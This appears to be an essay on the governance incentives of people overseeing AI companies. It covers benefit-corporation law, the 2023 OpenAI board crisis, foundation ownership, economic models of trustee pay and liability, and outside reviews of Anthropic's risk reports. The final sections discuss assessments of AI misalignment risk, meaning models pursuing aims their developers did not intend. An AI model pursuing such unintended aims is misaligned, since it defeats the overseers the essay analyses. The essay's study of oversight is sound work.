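Delaware law gives directors of public benefit corporations a safe harbor because it is hard to judge whether they have balanced competing interests properly. The law treats them as having met their duties in a balancing decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict unless it would at an ordinary company.

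In July 2026, a Delaware judge applied the safe harbor for the first time to a deal that changed who controlled a company. *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. According to Reed Smith, MPower was running short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would also convert their debt into shares. This would raise their holding from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee evaluating the deal had breached its duties.

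Under the Revlon standard, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary company who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available. According to Cooley (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that he could not apply this standard to MPower's directors, because the law required them to consider other interests as well as the price. He suggested that courts might instead use a modified test, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". He did not have to work out what that test would involve, because he dismissed every claim on the basis of the safe harbor.

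Morrison Foerster (2026) adds that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the stockholders cannot bring the same claims again. The committee was independent and had no financial interest in the deal, and the stockholders failed to overcome the safe harbor. But the decision is a limited precedent because it comes from a trial court and concerns a small company that urgently needed money. Later judges might defer less to directors of a rich company who had more time and better alternatives.

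If the reasoning holds, Anthropic's directors could turn down a very high bid because they thought the buyer would be careless with the company's models. They could also delay a product for safety tests without much legal risk. The safe harbor removes a legal reason to put profit first. But like the business judgment rule, it protects a decision to launch just as much, so it doesn't give directors a legal reason to put safety first.

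Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, so people whom a dangerous product might hurt cannot use it to sue the directors. The offering made it easier for stockholders to sue. At an unlisted company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be about $28 billion worth at Anthropic's offering price. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds could afford. Stockholders would still have to overcome the safe harbor.

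### Why a share offering exposes directors more than trustees

Selling shares to the public also exposed Anthropic's directors to claims under Section 11, which covers false statements in a registration statement. In Srinivasan's study, shares fell by an average of 13% after downward restatements. If a false statement came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to 13% below the offering price, people who had bought in the offering could claim up to about $12 billion, slightly more than the Section 11 claim against WorldCom's directors.

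But WorldCom was bankrupt, whereas Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the offering. Investors would have little reason to pursue its outside directors' savings. The directors would be in much greater danger if the same event destroyed the company's finances and revealed that its registration statement had been false.

Section 11 applies to directors, people who sign the registration statement, and some others involved in the sale, such as underwriters, but it does not mention people who elect directors. Federal law can also make whoever controls a liable company share its liability, so investors could still argue that the trust controls Anthropic. Anthropic's status as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules might help that argument, although the legal tests differ.

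A trustee accused in this way would have a defense if they did not know of the facts behind the claim and had no reasonable grounds to believe they existed. This defense is easier to make for a trustee who stayed out of the company's affairs, so one who read every draft and asked about every risk might be easier to sue, even though they would be a better overseer.

Under the 2023 terms, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders that have held a large enough percentage of the equity for long enough. The trust is meant to benefit humanity, but members of the public have no right to sue as beneficiaries, because Delaware allows a trust to serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Everyone with a clear right to enforce the agreement has a financial interest in Anthropic. They would have an obvious reason to sue if the trustees were reckless with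 the company's value, but much less reason to object if the trustees were too relaxed about safety, at least until an accident hurt the share price.

Delaware law also lets a trust agreement release trustees from liability for nearly anything except willful misconduct, and indemnify them to the same extent. This protection is broader than the exculpation a company's charter can give directors, and with it even a careless trustee would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

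### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit parent had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors, none of whom held equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

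On November 17 the outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as its chair. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Many of them had a large financial interest in the outcome. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days.

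Having no equity probably made it easier for the outside directors to dismiss Altman. A director with $10 million in OpenAI shares would have had good reason to hesitate before dismissing a chief executive whom investors admired. But having no equity did not help the directors withstand the reaction. Although they had the legal power to dismiss him, employees could quit and investors could withhold funding, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any staff or money.

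Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs. Sutskever had to leave even though he had publicly expressed regret for the decision and signed the employees' letter.

Their later careers suggest that the penalty was mostly confined to OpenAI. Toner stayed at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and became its interim head in 2025. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that soon raised billions of dollars. Similarly, Chinese directors who dissented were more likely to lose their seat at the company they had criticized, but no more likely to lose seats elsewhere.

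The comparison is loose because investors backed Sutskever for his research, not his record as a director, and Toner's work did not depend on invitations from corporate boards. Someone who earned a living from such invitations might have suffered much more. These directors may also have been willing to act because they did not rely on such invitations for a living.

Later testimony suggests that personal relationships also mattered. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct at the outside directors' request, but kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions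 disappear.

If Sutskever's account is right, a majority without equity was not enough, and directors also had to be willing to oppose someone they knew well. His testimony is one participant's view, given nearly two years later, when he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

He also recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to his testimony, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was legally reasonable because OpenAI's nonprofit owed its duty to humanity, but it would have been very unusual coming from a director with a large shareholding.

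A federal court dismissed Musk's suit in May 2026 after a jury trial that lasted several weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Musk planned to appeal. Although the suit failed, it put the directors' private conversations on the public record years later. This could make directors more careful about what they say and do, but it could equally lead them to write less down.

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, so the episode is limited evidence of how directors respond to a dangerous product. The directors also explained so little at the time that other boards had no good way to judge whether they had been brave, careless or both.

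### The OpenAI Foundation's board

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of directors, and its share has no financial value.

The foundation's stake creates an incentive even for a director who owns no equity. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reported in March 2026, the foundation's 26% would be worth about $220 billion. If delaying a product reduced the company's value by 10%, the foundation would have about $22 billion less to spend on charity. A conscientious director might hesitate to approve the delay because it would hurt a cause they cared about. Anthropic's trustees do not face this problem in the same way, since the trust owns nothing that would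 lose value.

Many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The company can pay its directors in equity, so someone on both boards could receive equity as a company director, though not as a foundation director. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even without shares, they would have to judge decisions they had helped to make as company directors.

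OpenAI has kept two of its foundation's directors partly separate from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings, but as a non-voting observer. Both can follow the company closely without being responsible for its profits.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, Kolter's committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. It has this power under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general. The company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. In the example of the 2% chance of serious harm, these directors would not have to justify the delay as good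 for business.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, however, a group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. By default, Altman or a person he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to change the result, so a member who has doubts but says nothing will usually attract no attention.

### What state attorneys general can enforce

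The foundation has no stockholders who could sue its directors for neglecting its mission. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can investigate them and sue directors who misuse their assets. OpenAI has also given California's attorney general written commitments on the foundation's control of the company and the committee's power to stop a release.

An attorney general may be a more credible threat to outside directors than private investors are. Black and colleagues found five cases outside the United States in which outside directors had paid damages or settlements, and government officials led all five. An attorney general might likewise pursue the foundation's directors even if they had little money.

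But an attorney general can enforce a commitment only after learning that someone may have broken it. If the committee never used its power to stop a release, every model may have been safe, or members may not have wanted to cause trouble. Aprill pointed out that it is very hard to know how well a company like OpenAI is governed, because it does not have to publish much. A charity must report its directors' pay in a public tax return each year, so outsiders can check that part of the foundation directors' incentives. But they cannot look up how hard a director pressed the safety staff, or whether anyone on the committee wanted to stop a release and gave way.

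## Whether weak personal incentives suit judgments about catastrophe

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, have little to fear from lawsuits and work mostly out of public view. Such weak incentives would invite neglect in many jobs, but a serious economic argument supports them for people whose most important work nobody can measure. Preventing a catastrophe is that kind of work, because success leaves no visible result.

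### Flat pay for work that nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could reward results. One of its examples is teaching. A school can test whether students have learned basic skills, but it has no good test of curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers according to test results, they will spend more time on the tested skills and less on everything else. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

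A director has a similar pair of tasks. Helping the company grow affects its sales and share price, while looking for rare dangers usually has no visible result. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for the measurable task is:

reward for growth = (value of an hour on growth − value of an hour on safety × safety hours displaced) ÷ (1 + cost of risk)

"Safety hours displaced" means the hours of safety work the director drops for each extra hour spent on growth. The cost of risk reflects how much the director dislikes pay that depends partly on luck. Suppose an hour on growth is worth $1,000 and an hour on safety $3,000. If each hour on growth displaces 0.2 hours of safety work, the top line is $1,000 − $600 = $400, so some reward for growth makes sense. If it displaces 0.5 hours, the top line is $1,000 − $1,500 = −$500, and the company should not reward growth at all.

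Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage is best when each hour spent on one task is taken from the other and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Suppose a director is content to work 100 hours, and the value of the work is the hours on growth multiplied by the hours on safety. A director on a flat fee doesn't mind how the time is divided, and so will spend 50 hours on each if asked, for a value of 2,500. With even a tiny bonus for growth, each hour on safety would cost the director some of that bonus, so the director would spend all the time on growth and the value would fall to zero.

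They also recommend grouping measurable tasks into one job with strong incentives and unmeasurable tasks into another with weak ones. Anthropic's structure resembles this. Founders who each hold nearly $20 billion of stock run the business, and trustees who hold no stock choose most of the directors who oversee it.

The argument assumes that people will do some work without a reward. In the model, workers enjoy their work up to some limit. A trustee whose limit is five hours a year will work five hours for flat pay.

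It also assumes that, up to that limit, the worker has no preference between the tasks. This assumption is the weakest for trustees, because approving a product is more pleasant than opposing one. If a tiny bonus for growth can stop all work on safety, the chief executive's gratitude might do so too. Flat pay therefore works only if nobody else rewards the wrong task. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that an employer should restrict employees' outside activities most tightly when it cannot measure performance. This would justify a ban on trustees later taking a job at the company, as well as the ban on their owning its shares.

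### Honest bias and commitment to the mission

A financial stake can also change what people believe. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that auditors seldom consciously decide to approve false accounts. More often they make a series of small concessions to a client, each of which seems reasonable, and gradually come to see the accounts as the client does. Threatening to punish deliberate fraud does little to prevent this, because the auditors think they are being fair.

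This is a good reason not to give trustees shares, and it has support from the experiment in which students without stock-based pay were the most objective about a company's accounts. But auditors were biased even though US rules already barred them from owning shares in the companies they audited. Their bias came largely from wanting to keep the client and from long relationships with its managers. A trustee without shares may likewise admire the founders and want to keep the seat.

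Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, give a more hopeful argument for weak incentives. In their model, some workers care about an organization's mission and will work for it without much of a bonus. These workers tend to end up at organizations whose mission they share, and those organizations can rely less on incentive pay. A modest flat fee might help with this sorting. If one candidate would join the trust for $50,000 because she cares about safety, and another wants $200,000, a fee of $100,000 attracts only the first.

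But a seat on the trust also brings prestige, access to powerful people and early knowledge of an important technology, and someone who wanted those things would accept the $100,000 fee too.

A trustee can also care about the mission without being cautious. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A trustee who agreed might be very reluctant to delay a product, because falling behind would seem dangerous too.

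### Danish companies whose owners have no personal stake

Many Danish companies are controlled by people with almost no financial incentive to run them well. A founder gives a controlling stake to a nonprofit called an industrial foundation, whose board usually chooses its own successors. Such foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

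*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) covers 110 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. The foundations' directors received a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year, and one in ten received nothing. Only the government could remove them against the board's wishes, and only for gross violations. Career concerns are unlikely to have motivated them, because their average age was 64, nearly ten years above the average at investor-owned companies.

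Earlier studies had found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as other Danish companies. That comparison may flatter them, because foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then disappear from the data. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore compared foundation-owned companies with one another. They gave each company one point for each of these features:

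- No more than two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.
- Private investors own some of the company.
- Some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation has its own office.
- The foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

No company could score more than five, because the measure treats private investors and traded shares as alternatives. Hansmann and Thomsen called the quality they were trying to measure "managerial distance" in an earlier version of the research, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). A high score means that the foundation's board is separate from the company's managers and can see clearly how the company is doing.

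Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference compared with the average return of 5.0%. Each point also raised the odds of a company replacing its chief executive in a given year by a factor of 1.6. This relationship seemed stronger when profits were low, as we would expect if distance helps boards act on bad results.

Profitable companies can more easily afford separate offices and attract outside investors, so higher profits might have caused the higher scores. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 companies. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but 1998 profits did not predict higher scores later. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the effect was small and not significant. Few companies changed their governance in those years, so this comparison could not show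 much. Some lasting difference between the companies could still explain the main result.

Hansmann and Thomsen think the directors may come to see themselves as the founder's heirs, with a duty to keep the company successful. Distance might also make it harder for managers to win them over. The data cannot separate these explanations, but both are encouraging for trustees without equity.

The study is a weaker precedent for judgments about catastrophe. The directors did well on a result that accountants measure every year, and distance seems to have helped partly by making those measurements harder to ignore. Trustees who oversee AI safety have no equivalent of a profit figure. The Danish directors also shared the founder's goal of a thriving company, whereas Anthropic's trustees may have to restrain a thriving company.

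Denmark's foundation-owned banks are a more worrying comparison. Hansmann and Thomsen left them out of the sample, mainly for accounting reasons. Of 17 savings associations that became stock corporations after 1988, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, partly because the foundations' directors had monitored them badly. A reckless bank can look very profitable until it collapses, and the same could be true of an AI company, so these banks are a better guide to one than a brewery is.

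The banks' directors may have failed because they were too close to management, since the law required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board. Denmark repealed this rule in 2011. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar overlap with its company, but Anthropic's trustees have no seats on the company's board. In the Danish sample, returns were highest when one or two people sat on both boards, and below average when nobody did. Only 7% of the companies had no overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trustee who attended Anthropic's board meetings might be useful.

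Other research by Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and survive longer than companies with other owners. Survival is a better proxy than profit for what a safety trustee should care about. But a company can survive for a century while harming other people, and low borrowing mainly protects the company itself.

### What blocking a release costs a trustee

Removing a trustee's shares removes a reason to approve a dangerous product but gives the trustee no reason to block it. Suppose a trustee has the deciding vote on whether to release a new model. Blocking it would certainly cost the trustee $100,000, because lost goodwill would reduce the chance of reappointment and lead to fewer invitations and job offers. Approving it carries a 1% chance of disaster. After a disaster, the trustee would have a 50% chance of being held to account and losing $2 million in damages and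 future income.

expected cost of approving = 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $10,000

Blocking is therefore ten times as expensive for the trustee as approving. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI trustees, but the result survives quite large changes:

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which blocking becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill lost by blocking | $100,000 | Below $10,000 |
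| Chance of disaster | 1% | Above 10% |
| Chance of being held to account | 50% | None (even certainty costs only $20,000) |
| Personal loss if held to account | $2 million | Above $20 million |
| Credit gained by blocking | $0 | Above $90,000 |
| Personal distress at having approved a disaster | $0 | Above the equivalent of $9 million |

Several smaller changes together would also reverse the result. With a 3% chance of disaster, a 90% chance of being held to account and a $4 million loss, approving would have an expected cost of $108,000.

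Giving the trustee shares would strengthen the incentive to approve the model. Suppose the trustee owned $600,000 of stock, which would fall by 10% if the company delayed the model and become worthless after a disaster. Blocking would then cost the trustee $160,000, including $60,000 from the fall in the stock. Approving would have an expected cost of about $16,000, including $6,000 for a 1% chance of losing the full $600,000. The ban on equity narrows the gap from $144,000 to $90,000, but the trustee would still lose more by blocking.

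The trustee's expected cost does not depend on the size of the disaster. A 1% chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage is an expected loss of $1 billion to everyone else and $10,000 to the trustee. If the damage were a thousand times greater, the trustee's expected cost would still be $10,000. It would also be $10,000 if the feared disaster were minor and the model useful, so that blocking it would be a mistake. The trustee therefore has the same reason to approve the model in every case.

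Conscience is the only input in the table that needs no observer and no court. Some people may readily give up $9 million to avoid helping to cause a disaster. OpenAI's outside directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 despite the risk to their seats, though not over a dangerous product. The case for weak incentives therefore depends mostly on choosing people with strong consciences and limiting what they lose by objecting, and flat pay will not make up for a failure in either.

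### Losses larger than anyone's wealth

Courts cannot take more than a person has, which limits how much higher damages can change the calculation. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analyzed how this weakens liability. A person with $2 million has the same financial reason to avoid causing $100 billion of harm as to avoid causing $2 million of harm.

The problem is less severe if careful trustees do not have to pay. Suppose reading the safety evidence properly costs a trustee $8,000 in time and lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.7%. If trustees must pay $2 million after any disaster, reading reduces their expected loss from $20,000 to $14,000. That saves only $6,000, so the trustee won't bother. If trustees must pay only when they have been careless, reading removes the $20,000 expected loss, so it is worth the $8,000. Liability for carelessness can therefore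 work even when the harm is far greater than the trustee's wealth, provided that a court can recognize care.

Making trustees pay regardless of how careful they were would also affect rich and ordinary trustees differently. With $100,000 of goodwill at stake and a 50% chance of being held to account, a trustee with $2 million to lose would block a release only if the chance of disaster was above 10%, while one with $50 million to lose would block it if the chance was above 0.4%. Neither threshold depends on how much harm the product might do or how useful it is.

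Disgrace has a limit too, because people can lose only the reputation they have. Both penalties also depend on courts to award damages and employers to refuse a job, and these might not exist after the worst disasters. Suppose the 1% risk consists of a 0.9% chance of a serious accident and a 0.1% chance of a collapse that leaves nobody to investigate. The expected personal penalty is then $9,000, all of it from the accident.

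The trustee would probably die in such a collapse, and so has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on courts or reputation. If the trustee values their own life at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use for a life saved, avoiding a 0.1% risk of death is worth $13,000 to them. This is more than the expected penalty but far less than $100,000. Managers and founders face the same risk, so it does not make a trustee more cautious than the people the trustee is supposed to restrain.

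People outside the company also have little influence over its directors. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that directors have strong reasons not to help employees, communities or others at shareholders' expense, because shareholders elect them, they own stock, and other companies value a record of good returns. In later research with Kobi Kastiel, they examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states where the law let directors consider other groups' interests. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but did very little to protect anyone else.

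Much of this argument does not apply to Anthropic's trustees, who own no stock and do not depend on shareholders for their seats. The trustees therefore have fewer reasons to neglect outsiders than the directors in those sales did. But outsiders cannot vote for, remove or sue a trustee, so they cannot reward one for protecting them or punish one for failing to.

Most proposals for improving the trustees' incentives would change one or more of the inputs in the calculation. Some would also create new problems.

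### Published votes and reasons

If a company or its trustees published each vote with a short explanation, a trustee who objected could get some credit. In the calculation, that credit would have to be worth more than $90,000. Chinese directors who dissented publicly gained seats at other companies, so this is possible for a trustee who wants such seats. After a disaster, observers could also use the explanations to see which trustees had noticed the danger and which had ignored it. Even when nothing went wrong, they could judge whether the reasoning was sensible.

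As in Levit and Malenko's model, publicity would backfire if AI companies and their founders controlled most future appointments. Trustees might also settle everything in private and publish a bland explanation they could all sign.

Some evidence comes from a similar committee at the Federal Reserve, whose members unexpectedly learned in 1993 that the public would be able to read transcripts of their meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that less experienced members then seemed to prepare more thoroughly but also became more likely to conform. They judged the overall effect to be positive. The Federal Reserve waits about five years before it releases its transcripts, and a delay would suit an AI company too, since an honest explanation might describe a security weakness or help a competitor. But a trustee close to retirement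 may not care about receiving credit in five years.

### Longer terms

Anthropic's trustees need their colleagues' support every year, so one who annoys the others can lose the seat within months. A single six-year term with no reappointment would remove this risk. If this risk accounted for $60,000 of the $100,000 in lost goodwill, removing it would reduce the cost of blocking to $40,000, still four times the expected cost of approving.

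Chinese directors in their final term were more willing to dissent than those who could be reappointed, which suggests that the hope of reappointment modestly discourages dissent. Danish foundation directors tend to serve longer than directors of investor-owned companies and nearly always choose when to leave.

A long term also protects trustees who do nothing, and might leave a five-person trust with a passive member for six years. Removing trustees who miss too many meetings would help a little, but a trustee can attend every meeting and contribute nothing. A trustee with no hope of reappointment may also start looking for another job, possibly at the company.

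Longer terms would not protect the trust from stockholders either. Under the terms that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required majority was to increase over time. Even a trustee with a secure seat might therefore hesitate to provoke stockholders who could take away the trust's powers.

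### Pay held back for years

The trust could hold part of each trustee's pay in a separate account and release it only if no disaster happened for many years. This would help with decisions that take a long time to go wrong, and the incentive would continue after a trustee retired. Nobody would have to prove fault, so a trustee could not hope to keep the money by escaping blame.

A trustee would need to have built up $9 million in the account to make blocking the cheaper choice. With $1 million, a 1% chance of losing it would add $10,000 to the cost of approving, for a total of $20,000. Waiting weakens the incentive further. To someone who values money 10% less for each year of delay, $1 million in 15 years is worth about $206,000 today.

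An account of $9 million would also attract people who did not care about the mission, and a trustee with that much at stake might help conceal an accident or argue that it wasn't a disaster. If blocking a release never put the money at risk, the trustee would have a financial reason to block useful products too. The company should also not hold the money, because trustees who would lose it in a bankruptcy might hesitate to approve an expensive delay.

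It would be unfair to take the money from a trustee who had voted against the release. But if the trust exempted everyone who objected, trustees could protect themselves by objecting to everything risky while expecting the others to approve it. After the Kangmei judgment, many Chinese directors said they could not express an opinion, and they may have done so to protect themselves in a similar way.

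### Personal liability for reckless approval

A law could require trustees to pay from their own pockets, without insurance, if they approved a release recklessly. Recklessness might mean not reading the safety evidence, or ignoring a specific warning without giving a reason. By Shavell's logic, this could work even for trustees of ordinary wealth, because they could avoid liability entirely by doing the reading. A trustee with $2 million who faced a 1% chance of disaster, and certain liability if it happened, would have an expected loss of $20,000. That is enough to justify ten or more hours with the safety staff's evidence.

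But a trustee who had read everything and recorded a reason could then approve the release without fear of liability, even if the reason was poor. The law would reduce neglect without making anyone braver. The definition would also have to cover trustees who chose not to look, because if only those who knew of a danger were liable, trustees could avoid liability by never asking about one.

The main drawback would probably be losing good candidates, as happened when India made independent directors liable. The defensive paperwork that Black and colleagues warn about could also be a problem. In a field where courts have little experience, lawyers might advise trustees to commission reports from expensive consultants rather than think for themselves.

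Someone, most likely a public official, would also have to bring the case. The four Australian cases in which outside directors paid all came from Project Icarus, a campaign that a new head of the country's securities regulator started to take "credible and visible enforcement actions". Deterrence that depends on one energetic official may disappear when that official leaves.

### Outside reviews as a yardstick

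The other remedies mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, or depend on observers being able to judge a trustee's reasoning. Regular reviews by outside experts could give observers a basis for judging it before anything goes wrong. The trustees would write down their own judgment of the company's safety case, and observers could compare it with the reviewers' later findings.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has started to publish such reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather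 than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

That distinction would be a good test for a trustee. A trustee who accepted the low rating because the safeguards looked strong would have reached METR's conclusion for a reason METR did not find convincing. The difference would matter a great deal once the models became more capable.

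Anthropic's revisions and disclosures provide other ways to test trustees' judgment. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Trustees who had asked in writing in the spring how anyone knew the filters were working would have a record of good judgment.

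Observers could score trustees as they score weather forecasters. Suppose that in early 2026 the trustees had estimated the chance that METR would find Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not support its conclusion that the risk was very low. One standard method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A trustee who had said 70% would score (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and one who had said 20% would score 0.64. A single question proves little, but after 20 or 30, the other trustees would know much more about whose judgment to trust when deciding on reappointments.

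Scores like these would measure agreement with METR, which may be wrong. Trustees who wanted a good score could learn to predict the reviewers instead of examining the evidence, and the company would lose a second opinion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem would also arise again, because a trustee whose reappointment depended heavily on the scored questions would have less reason to look for dangers that no reviewer had thought of. It would be safer to treat the scores as one piece of evidence and not to base pay on them.

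The claims also need to be precise enough to score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one form of misalignment as "very unlikely" and another risk as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

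The reviewers' independence is a concern because the company controls what they see and may control what they publish. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much better access for two documents it published in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could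 help other AI developers. The trustees have a broad right to ask the company for information, so they may be able to read the redacted evidence. Observers could then see whether a trustee agreed with METR, but not whether the trustee had a good reason.
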